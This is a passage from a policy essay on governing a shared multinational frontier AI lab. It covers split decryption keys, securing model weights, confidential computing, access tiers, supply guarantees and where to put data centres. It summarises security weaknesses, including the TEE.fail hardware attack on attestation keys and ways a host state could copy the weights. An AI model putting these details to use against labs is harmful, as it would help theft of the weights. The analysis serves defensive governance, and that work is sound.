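Here *s* is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Any six shares determine the curve and therefore *s*. With five shares, every possible key fits equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not help. (Real systems use only the remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

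### Six keys out of nine

Under Forethought's rule, any four of the nine founders can keep the model locked, because the remaining five do not have enough shares. The lab can also lose three shares and still recover the model. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States, so six allies could unlock the model without Washington.

Forethought intends this as protection in case the United States tries to take over the project. It works only if the allies can also access the encrypted weights and enough chips. If the only encrypted copy is in Texas, the allies can't use their six shares to decrypt it.

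The keys would also give the allies a power that the voting rules deny them. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any release that needed two-thirds, but six allies could still physically unlock the weights. Washington would surely notice this and might demand that no one unlock the model without an American share. Shamir's method allows a compromise, because one member can hold several shares:

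| Rule | Allies the US needs to unlock the model | Allies needed to unlock it without the US | Allies the US needs to block unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share each; six of nine needed | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Three shares for the US, one for each ally; eight of eleven needed | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| An American share is compulsory, along with five of the eight allies' | 5 | Impossible | 0 |

Any four allies can block action under all three rules. A compulsory American share would reproduce the Thor arrangement, in which Britain could prevent a launch but not ensure one. With eleven shares, the allies could act without the United States if all eight agreed, which is a reasonable fallback if Washington rejects the six-of-nine rule. Forethought's draft treaty does not mention the keys, so drafters would have to add whichever rule they choose.

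The agreement should also specify what happens to a member's key share when it leaves. Issuing new shares of the same key is not enough, since six old shares could still be combined to recover it. The lab has to encrypt the weights with a new key, and the old encrypted copies remain a risk if anyone has kept them. A departing member should not be able to help unlock later models, whatever claim it has to a copy.

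### The model has to be open to run

Ordinary chips must decrypt the weights before calculating with them, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy the weights. The other members' keys give them no control over that copy. A host state planning to take over the lab would therefore wait until the members had unlocked the latest model.

The weights are exposed even earlier, during the months of training. Encrypting them afterwards does not help if the host has already copied them. The operator of the computer that makes the key could also copy the whole key before handing out the shares. Partners should therefore have their own engineers at the training cluster from the first day and inspect the computer that makes the key.

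In principle, the members could use the weights without ever decrypting them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate together without revealing their inputs to one another. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) rules out both for training large neural networks, because homomorphic encryption requires far too much computation and secure multiparty computation too much communication. No lab is known to run a frontier model either way.

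Martic and colleagues preferred model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the network and all of them must take part in running it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found little prior work on it and called for further proofs of concept. Delay would be a problem for a lab spread over several continents. If sending each token (a word or piece of a word) through all the sites took 0.3 seconds, a 1,000-token answer would take five minutes. Any single member could also stop the model, unless others held a spare copy of its part. A member with most of the network might also be able to train a replacement for the rest.

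### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is the most practical attempt to protect weights in use. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner and ordinary software cannot read. It also provides attestation, a report on which chip is running which code, signed with a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Before sending its share, each founder can check that the report comes from a genuine chip running the approved code. If the host has changed the software, the report should not match and the founder can withhold its share.

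The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested a similar set-up with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and an enclave kept each side's material secret from the other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that both sides could approve or refuse each computation, and that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The test shows that a government and a company can share control of a model for a short, defined task. The partners had not yet scaled the set-up to the largest frontier models, and a shared lab would have to keep it running continuously on thousands of chips.

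Current chips still have serious weaknesses. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, point to several:

- Data must be unencrypted while the chip calculates, so the computing cores themselves are a target for physical attack. The manufacturers' own threat models exclude such attacks.
- Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who defeats that processor may not need to defeat the AI chip.
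- An attacker can combine operations that are each permitted into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

In October 2025 American researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses less than 1,000 dollars of equipment to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation, and could then make unprotected AI computing look protected. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator always has.

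Partners would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer, because the chips accept new firmware (the built-in software that controls them) only if the manufacturer has signed it. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American. If Washington ordered one of them to sign altered firmware, a partner's checks might not reveal it. A lab outside the United States would have the same problem unless it found chips from other manufacturers.

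Confidential computing is still worth having because it makes theft harder for hackers and most employees. But a partner should not rely on it against a host state with specialist laboratories and plenty of time. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and erase their secrets, but warn that these features take years to develop. Until then, partners' engineers could watch the machines in person.

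Forethought would also give every founder's leaders a switch to shut down the data centres. Since the United States might reject this, Forethought offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Either measure could stop a host from using the lab's machines, but neither would recover weights the host had already moved elsewhere.

### What extra copies cost

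Sealed copies in every member country would protect partners from a cut-off much better than keys do, but each one gives thieves another chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in any year and that the sites' risks are independent. With nine sites, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

Over five years, the chance that a copy is stolen from at least one of the sites rises to about 60%, compared with 10% for a single site. Every copy contains the whole model, so one theft is enough to expose all of it.

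The risks are correlated, because the sites would probably use the same chips and software, so one flaw could expose them all. If half of each site's 2% risk comes from such a shared flaw, the yearly chance of at least one theft falls to about 10%, because many of the thefts would happen together. Extra copies therefore look somewhat less dangerous than they would if the risks were independent.

For split keys it has the opposite effect. If each founder had an independent 2% chance of losing its share in a given year, the chance that a thief would get six of the nine shares that year would be about one in 200 million. If all nine founders kept their shares in the same type of device, and that type had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk would be about 1%. The founders should therefore buy their devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to links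 between secure sites, requiring traffic to pass through two encryption devices from different companies.

The sites are also unequal. If eight had a yearly risk of 1% and the ninth had 10%, the total would again be about 17%. Removing the ninth would cut it to 8%, while removing one of the others would hardly change it. Attackers add to the problem by looking for the weakest site. Whether every member with a copy can protect it therefore matters more than whether the lab has eight copies or nine. A copy that a small partner cannot secure endangers the other members too, though the partner may find it unfair to be refused one.

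### How well labs resist theft

The most widely used scale for this comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Their 2024 report covers 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive was a co-author. It defines five security levels:

| Level | Attackers a lab at this level can probably stop |
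|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A shared frontier lab would be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker SL5 is meant to stop as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars and methods well ahead of anything public.

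Today's labs are far from that. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met SL3. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in August Anthropic itself had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer met that standard of protection either.

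Recent incidents fit this assessment. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model, as part of a bug-hunting programme. Earlier in the year, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These incidents don't show that a spy service could copy a frontier model, but the intruders got in without needing a spy service's resources.

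Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They would keep the weights in single-building enclaves with no direct network connection to one another, inside a larger network with no link to the outside world. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to go unnoticed.

This limit works better for a research lab than for a public service. If each active user receives 400 bytes of text a second, for example, an outward connection just large enough for 1,000 users would take 58 days to carry two terabytes, while one for 100,000 users would take 14 hours. A sealed copy that served a whole country would therefore lose much of this protection.

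*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that private companies may be unable to stop state thieves without government help. The United States and Britain have large intelligence agencies that could provide it, but New Zealand has far less to offer. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet staff who are not American citizens, which a shared lab would need to do for many of its employees. Even if nobody could steal the weights, staff could still leak the lab's methods, and rivals could train on the model's answers.

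### More key holders than running sites

The members can spread the keys and encrypted files widely while running the model in only a few places. Nine founders could each hold a share of the key and an encrypted copy of the weights, with only three sites able to decrypt them. At the illustrative 2% per site, the yearly risk of theft from those sites would be about 6%, compared with 17% if all nine founders had such a site. At least one site should be outside the lead state, with enough chips to serve the partners if the others closed. A lab should open another site only after independent testers find that it meets the same security level as the existing ones.

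Encrypted copies are not completely safe. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. The founders could deliver their shares in person on hardware tokens to avoid relying on encryption that someone may soon break. They should also assume that a spy service will keep any encrypted file it steals and try again later to decrypt it.

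The members then have to decide how long each unlocking lasts. If the machines needed six approvals every month, four founders could soon stop a misused model, but they could also cut off everyone else. Yearly approvals would make supply more secure, but a refusal would take much longer to have an effect. Monthly approvals make sense at a site in the lead state, where partners mainly fear a takeover, and yearly ones at a site meant to protect partners from a cut-off. The time limits would have to run on hardware that the host could not easily alter, and for now partners would still need their own staff in the building.

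A coalition without the United States should be just as careful about its largest member. If France hosted the only site running the model, a share of the key would let Canada and Japan block the next model, but France could still cut off their access to the current one by running the machines only for itself. A partner that cannot get a running site outside the host's control should treat its share as a veto and seek a separate guarantee of access.

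## Fix which models each partner may use, and guarantee the supply

A lab owned by several states would guarantee its members access to its models, according to AMC Insights (2026). But "access" can mean anything from typing questions into a web page to keeping a copy of the model in a national data centre. The founding agreement should therefore define several tiers of access before it guarantees any of them.

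### Six access tiers

| Tier | Need it meets | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Office work, schools, science, business | Every partner, countries that only contribute money, and some outsiders |
| Priority capacity | Services that cannot wait when the lab is overloaded, such as hospitals and power grids | Every partner; paying countries for a short list of services |
| Adaptation | Better performance in national languages, law and administration | Every partner and the firms it licenses |
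| Fewer restrictions | Cyberdefence, intelligence, military planning | Named agencies that pass a security check |
| AI research | Testing models for dangers and building better ones | The lab's staff and partners' safety institutes |
| Local copy | Keeping services running if someone cuts the partner off | Partners with a site that independent testers have approved |

A country can skip some of these tiers and still receive others. New Zealand might want a local copy of the ordinary model for its hospitals and have no use for a model that writes attack code. Treating the tiers as separate permissions is safer than giving a trusted partner all six.

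After ordinary queries, many governments will care most about adapting the model to their own needs. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that adapting open models to national languages, legal systems, farming and health care delivers most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training. A shared lab could offer something similar without handing over its main model's weights. It would freeze the main model and train a small set of extra weights, often less than 1% of the model's size, on the partner's data. The partner could keep the extra weights, which are useless without the main model. The lab would have to retest each adapted model to check that its refusals still worked.

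Security agencies need some of those refusals removed. An ordinary model may decline to write code that exploits a software flaw, but defenders often need such code to prove that a flaw is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as "defenders-first". Armed forces may want even fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", a finding obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. If the shared lab makes such a version for American forces, partners' forces should be able to get it on the same terms. Some refusals, such as those on biological weapons, should stay for everyone.

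AI research is the most awkward tier because it can undermine the promise not to build. A partner could shorten its restart time by using the shared model to help its reserve team. An American contractor that used it to improve its own commercial models would gain even more. The same rule should cover both: members may use the model to build other frontier models only inside the lab or on projects they have jointly approved.

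Safety institutes need an exception. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and criticises the EU's Code of Practice for asking for "appropriate access" without defining it. The founding agreement could, for example, let each institute query the model without filters and train test versions of it on the lab's machines.

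### Countries that pay but do not vote

Leicht suggests a lower tier of membership in which paying countries would get access "one rung below" that of full members. That could mean older models, less capacity or fewer permitted uses. Older models would be a poor bargain, since a funder might get a better model by buying from an American company. A more sensible offer would be the newest general model, adaptation and some priority capacity, but not the versions with fewer restrictions.

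A country without votes also cannot stop the members from changing what its tier includes, so its minimum terms should be in a contract that the members cannot change without its consent.

Forethought offers outsiders less. Countries that stop training frontier models could buy cheap access, through an interface, to models the project chose to open. The draft treaty gives members no stronger right to the models than outsiders have. Members also receive votes, a share of the profits and the ability to buy frontier chips, but a partner that closed its lab under this text would have no guaranteed supply of models or chips.

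### What governments get today

The US government has the best access to American models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a Commerce Department centre review their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). An executive order in June added a voluntary preview for the government before any other "trusted partner" sees the model. RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models the preview covers, so outsiders can't see the criteria. By contrast, a published law gives the EU's AI Office its power to evaluate models.

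American agencies have good commercial terms too. In August 2025 Anthropic promised them its frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released", according to the US procurement agency GSA (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month.

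Allied governments have much weaker assurances. In February 2026 the White House spoke of empowering allies with "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Four months later, the June cut-off shut out the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). After Washington lifted the controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

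Since July, Anthropic and OpenAI have also needed US government approval for the lists of organisations that may use their cybersecurity models, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but sources who spoke to CNBC disagreed. So a lab that makes a deal with an allied government may no longer be free to keep it.

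The deals guarantee little. In October, Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic on safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The memorandum may help Singapore judge the models it uses, but it is not a supply contract, and memorandums of this kind are rarely enforceable.

Leicht proposed a more ambitious exchange in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. A big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer a lab about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years might ask for "access parity" in return. The agreement would have to specify whose access the country's would match. A lab could easily promise parity with other paying customers, but parity with the US government would conflict with the June preview.

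### What a supply guarantee must specify

Chatham House advises middle powers that rely on a superpower to put access guarantees, data provisions and the conditions for suspension in writing. Partners in a shared lab have given up more than ordinary customers have, so their supply guarantee should be stricter. It should cover the model version, capacity, confidentiality, military use, notice and a remedy.

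Partners should get the same version as the lead state, at the same time. If a model can find flaws in software that banks everywhere use, a country that gets the model 60 days late is exposed during that time to anyone who already has it. The clause should define "same version" to cover filters, tools and working time as well as weights. Models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer, so the lead state could get better results from identical weights by using ten times the compute per question.

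The guarantee should also say when partners must receive a new model. Anthropic's promise to US agencies covers capabilities as they "are released", which lets the company decide when to release them. A stronger clause would give partners the model within 24 hours of its first use by any agency or company of the lead state for anything except testing. Testing would need a time limit and a team from several members. Otherwise one government could use the model for months and call it a test.

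Confidentiality matters most for public services. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens, unlike companies that can switch suppliers, cannot opt out of the tax office or the health system. The lab should not train on partners' queries, show them to the host state or keep them longer than the partner allows. But it must still detect when somebody in a ministry asks for help with a biological weapon. Automatic filters could check queries inside the protected machines and send alerts to the partner's own authorities and a small panel of other members, who would see the text only if two of them agreed to open it.

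Even the number of queries can reveal something. If a defence ministry's traffic triples overnight, the operator may guess that a crisis has begun. The ministry could hide the increase by sending dummy queries, which wastes capacity, or by running its most sensitive work on a local copy of the model.

For military use, the guarantee should list what partners' forces may do with the model. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon excludes domestic mass surveillance and requires "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had broken down over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows that a developer and the forces that depend on its model can disagree about how it may be used. In a shared lab, the contractor should have no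 power to add restrictions, and any new rule the members agree on should not interrupt an operation already under way. Partners cannot always fall back on an open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military applications.

A reasonable notice clause would require 90 days' notice, written reasons and published criteria for any restriction on a model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office warns that customers and allies will plan around American models if Washington can restrict them without notice and on non-public grounds. The only exception would be the seven-day emergency suspension described earlier, which should apply only to the faulty version so that partners can go back to the previous one.

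The remedy has to be automatic, because a partner without a working model cannot wait for a court or a vote. The periods here are illustrative:

| Time without service | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The previous version keeps running |
| 24 hours | The partner may use the current version at a site outside the lead state |
| 14 days | Its payments go into a blocked account instead of to the lab |
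| 60 days | The limit on its own training runs lifts for two years |

Nobody would have to prove bad faith, so the remedy would also cover an accidental cut-off like the one in June. The second step works only if the outside site is already running the model under a long authorisation. If it needed fresh approvals from the key holders, the members could block the remedy. The last step has to run for two years because a partner that needs a year to restart would gain nothing from permission that ended when service resumed.

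### Dividing scarce capacity

A right to the newest model is worth little if the lab has no spare chips to run it. Abecassis and colleagues leave members to choose between equal licensing rights and benefits that depend on contributions. The choice matters when chips are short, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a lab normally has 1,000 units of inference capacity and an accident leaves it with 400. Its five members have the populations shown below and pay the shares shown. Each needs half a unit per million people to keep hospitals, power grids and armed forces running. The results are rounded:

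| Member | Population (millions) | Share of costs | Minimum need | By contribution | By population | Minimum first, the rest by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 70% | 170 | 280 | 229 | 242 |
| Japan | 124 | 12% | 62 | 48 | 84 | 74 |
| Germany | 84 | 10% | 42 | 40 | 57 | 52 |
| Canada | 41 | 6% | 21 | 24 | 28 | 27 |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2% | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

If capacity is divided by contribution, Japan gets 14 units less than its essential services need, while the United States has 110 units left over for office work. Dividing by population covers every member's minimum, but the United States would pay 70% of the costs for 57% of the capacity. The last column is a fair compromise. Members first receive their minimums, which total 297 units, and then divide the other 103 according to what they paid.

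Allocating capacity by population would become unworkable if a very large country joined. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would be entitled to 71% of the capacity. Its minimum at the same rate would be 725 units, more than the damaged lab has. The minimums should therefore depend on an audited list of essential services, with a cap for each member, rather than directly on population. If capacity fell below the sum of the minimums, each would shrink by the same proportion.

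Forethought's formula for sharing equity among countries in good standing divides half of it equally and half by population. It would work badly for allocating inference capacity during a shortage. New Zealand would receive 42 units, about 17 times its minimum, while the United States would receive 154, less than its minimum. A small country can collect dividends on extra equity, but it would gain nothing from inference capacity it didn't need.

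The reserve would also be more dependable if the lab paused its own experiments before cutting anyone's minimum, and if members lent out unused capacity only when they could get it back within minutes. In the example, the other four members' minimums add up to 127 units, so the site outside the United States needs at least that much capacity to supply them during a cut-off.

### When the lead state keeps the best model for itself

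The lead state could respect every clause above and still keep its partners from using the best models. For example, the American contractor could train a much better model in the shared lab and use it to write code and design experiments without ever "deploying" it. A guarantee that covered only deployed models would not give the partners access to that model. Leicht explains that this gap may widen because a developer whose internal coding agents are much better than the ones it sells can improve its next model faster than anyone outside.

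The guarantee should therefore cover models that the lab uses internally. Once the lab's staff begin to rely on a model, partners' staff in the lab should be able to use it too. The lab should then have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to finish its tests and supply the model to every member. The only exception should be a model that the members have voted to withhold from everyone.

Partners could look for a hidden model in four ways, none of them sufficient.

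Comparing the usage reports and chip tests that Belfield describes with the lab's declared list of models would show some secret training. Suppose a site has 500,000 H100-class chips and its reports account for only 85% of their time over 90 days. At the training rate assumed earlier, the missing 15% could have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly a quarter of Forethought's limit. Secret use of a finished model is much harder to detect, because a thousand chips, or 0.2% of the site, might serve many analysts.

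Signed reports from the machines could identify which weights are running. The partner would compare a digital fingerprint of its own model with that of the lead state's model. This would reveal a different model at a monitored site, but it would miss extra working time given to the same weights, because the fingerprint would not change. It would also miss anything run in an intelligence agency's private data centre, which would send no reports.

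Partners could detect differences in performance by giving the same hard problems to their own version and to the one American agencies use. Small differences take many problems to detect. If one version solves 70% of them and the other 75%, each has to attempt about 1,250 to give the testers an 80% chance of noticing. The lead state could also hide a difference by sending the test questions to the ordinary model, so the testers would have to work from randomly chosen agency accounts.

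Researchers from partner countries who work in the training teams are probably the best source of information about hidden models, because they would know which models their colleagues use. The agreement should protect them if they report one. An American export control could lock these researchers out, as it did Anthropic's foreign employees in June. Partners should treat a sudden loss of access for their own staff as a warning, and the time limit for remedies should run from the date of that loss.

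A model built by a secret government programme entirely outside the lab might escape all four. The supply guarantee cannot solve that problem, which falls under the promise not to build. Partners can only make such a programme harder to keep secret.

### Who may change the F-35's software

The F-35 fighter programme sorted its development partners into three levels. Britain, the only first-level partner, paid about 2 billion dollars. At the second level, Italy paid about 1 billion and the Netherlands about 800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid between 110 and 175 million to join the third. Partners at higher levels had more influence over the aircraft's design and more staff in the programme office.

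It did not bring control of the software. In 2006 Britain's minister for defence procurement, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade them independently. The US government promised that year to share what Britain needed to do so. But in 2009 an American programme official said no partner would receive the source code.

The partners got a narrower right to prepare their own mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise foreign radars and missiles. But Britain and Australia do this work in a joint laboratory at an American air base in Florida, and Norway and Italy have another at the same base. Israel was not in any of the three levels but negotiated permission to add its own electronics and software, evidently because its bargaining power mattered more than its formal status.

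Several partners objected on confidentiality grounds to the logistics system sending maintenance and operating data back to the United States. In 2018, years after the first partners had begun flying the aircraft, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, received a contract to build a filter that would let each country control what data it sent.

Mission data resembles the adaptation tier of a shared lab. The founding agreement should give a partner that pays early the right to adapt the model, the tools to do so, and a place to do the work on its own territory. Britain had to threaten to cancel its order to get part of this, and a partner that has already closed its own lab may have no comparable threat to make.

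### Fuel reserves and the right to enrich

Governments have also tried to make national enrichment plants unnecessary by guaranteeing reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to load one large reactor. It opened in 2017 and received its first uranium in 2019. A country that has kept its inspection commitments can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply fails for political reasons and no other supplier will help. The agency's director general decides whether a country meets these criteria, without a vote. Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes, and the United States also has a reserve.

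The offers have not persuaded countries to renounce enrichment. When six supplier countries proposed a guarantee in 2006 for states that did without their own plants, many developing countries saw it as an attempt to take away a right they held under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, on terms that preserve that right. No country is known to have drawn on the bank.

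The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, but many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers never kept that promise. Stauffacher concludes that a similar bargain over AI will be credible only if access is "real, funded, and early". That is a reason to supply partners for a year before the full training limit takes effect.

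The fuel bank's clear criteria are worth copying. Its uranium will still power a reactor in ten years, but a model sealed away in 2026 might be of little use by 2028, so a reserve for a shared lab would have to receive every new version, on machines that were already running.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran became part-owner of an enrichment plant instead of only buying fuel. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded the enrichment company Eurodif in 1973. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10% through a joint company with France. Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant, which France built at Tricastin, and expected to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium.

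After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back its nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded the loan back. The dispute lasted until 1991, when Iran and France settled and France completed repayments of about 1.6 billion dollars. Iran kept its shares but did not get the fuel. By most accounts, when Iran revived its nuclear programme and asked for uranium, France said the supply contract had expired. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

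France had an argument, since Iran had abandoned its own obligations and the two governments had become hostile. A partner in a shared lab should expect similar arguments if an election brings in a government that questions the project or misses a payment. The supply guarantee should allow a set period for making up a missed payment, and it should last as long as the partner's promise not to build, so that the partner is never bound by that promise without a guaranteed supply. Iran's shares also gave it no way to collect its tenth of the output, because the whole plant was in France.

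## Choose where the data centres stand and whose law governs them

A data centre abroad leaves partners as exposed as Eurodif's French plant left Iran. The founding agreement binds the host state under international law, but the host controls the police, the power grid and the courts, and can override the agreement in several ways:

- It can seize the machines by sending police or soldiers into the building.
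- It can cut the power. On Leicht's figures, a million chips draw nearly two gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Backup generators could not replace that for long.
- It can compel companies and staff. Belfield notes that the US Defense Production Act can make companies complete government orders before any others. Washington could use it to push partners' work to the back of the queue without seizing anything.
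- It can apply export controls, as the United States did in June 2026.

A host may cut off a data centre without acting in bad faith. In a winter power shortage, almost any government would do so before it cut off homes.

### Territory, ownership and chips

Moving a data centre abroad does not necessarily free it from the lead state. Take a site in Norway that an American cloud company owns and has filled with Nvidia chips. Three kinds of control apply to it, and the United States has two of them:

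| Source of control | Who has it here | What that government can do | What it cannot easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Norway | Enter the building, cut the power, detain staff | Reach chips and weights in other countries |
| Ownership of the facility | United States | Order the company to end the service or hand over data | Run the site if Norway and the local staff refuse |
| Nationality of the chip supplier | United States | Block new chips, spare parts and software updates | Stop installed chips, unless they need a licence to run |

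Abecassis and colleagues therefore want a lab that does not include the United States to minimise its use of compute that is foreign-owned or located outside its members' territory. The lab could rent compute at first, but they warn that this creates serious vulnerabilities over time. The provider could tamper with the model or cut off the service in a political crisis.

Partners in a US-led lab should also settle who owns the data centres. Forethought's draft treaty gives the lab ownership of the models but leaves this question open. If an American contractor owned the sites in Canada and Japan, Washington could order it to shut them down. The lab or a company from the host country should own each site outside the United States.

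### Three layouts

Belfield would put all the clusters in the United States and let American security agencies guard them, vet the staff and run the cyberdefence. This is meant to calm American fears about spies. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. This arrangement would leave the partners with no machines if the United States withdrew.

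Forethought gives the United States half of the data centres partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply is easier to expand. The draft treaty puts the other half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so read literally, this would allow all of the compute to be located there. The clause should include the words "other than the United States" and limit how much compute any one of the other members can host. It should also divide the compute by performance instead of by number of chips, or the partners could end up with the older chips.

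Abecassis and colleagues suggest that a lab without the United States should have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so that enough researchers work together in one place. Leicht would combine hosts that can build quickly with hosts that can build on a large scale. The candidates include Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal for renewable power, France and Finland for nuclear power, and former industrial areas in Germany that still have strong grid connections. Leicht expects some finance ministries to insist on a local site in return for their money, which would leave the lab with more sites to guard than it needed.

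### What it costs to split a training run

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of data and combine their corrections after every step. Two distant sites training a model with a trillion weights would each have to send the other about two terabytes per step. To add no more than one second to a ten-second step, the connection would have to carry 16 terabits a second, about 6% of the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. If the sites worked separately for 100 steps before combining their results, 160 gigabits a second would be enough to keep the average delay per step the same. But the two versions would drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same data.

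Large companies already train single AI models across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta for this purpose. Neither company has published how much the distance reduced training efficiency.

In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a small model, with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The chips were doing useful work 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the machines were in the United States. At those rates, the $6.6 billion training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would cost about $1.4 billion more if spread across continents, and about $0.3 billion more if spread within one country. The real figures could be quite different, because a frontier model is far larger and a government lab could pay for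 much better connections. Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrating compute in one place to keep only a marginal advantage.

Weaker security may be the bigger drawback. In the usual method, every site needs a full copy of the weights, so a run across four sites gives thieves four places to steal the unfinished model.

Inference is much easier to spread across sites because each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model. A hospital in Osaka can get its answer from a Japanese data centre while the site in Toronto is offline. Adapting a model to one country's needs can also happen locally. Some of the later stages of training can be partly spread out, because distant sites can run the current model to produce attempted solutions and send them back as text, which is far smaller than the weights.

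A sensible layout would therefore have one or two large training sites and more sites for inference. If the lead state hosts one training site, the second should be outside it and large enough to continue training on its own.

### If the largest host withdrew

This example uses Forethought's half-and-half layout and Leicht's figure of 3 million chips. The United States hosts 1.5 million of them and then withdraws. The distribution of the rest is invented, as is the assumption that essential services need 1,000 chips per million people. The last column uses the same chip speed as the earlier gigafactory estimate.

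| Partner | Chips on its territory | Needed for essential services | Left over | Time to train a model with 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 500,000 | 41,000 | 459,000 | 25 days |
| Australia | 300,000 | 27,000 | 273,000 | 42 days |
| Japan | 300,000 | 124,000 | 176,000 | 66 days |
| Germany | 200,000 | 84,000 | 116,000 | 100 days |
| South Korea | 100,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 | 8 months |
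| Britain | 100,000 | 69,000 | 31,000 | 1 year |
| Netherlands | 0 | 18,000 | −18,000 | Not possible |
| New Zealand | 0 | 5,000 | −5,000 | Not possible |

Six of the eight partners could keep their essential services running and would have enough spare chips to cover the Netherlands and New Zealand. The founding agreement should oblige the six to cover those two countries, since a promise made during a crisis would be less reliable.

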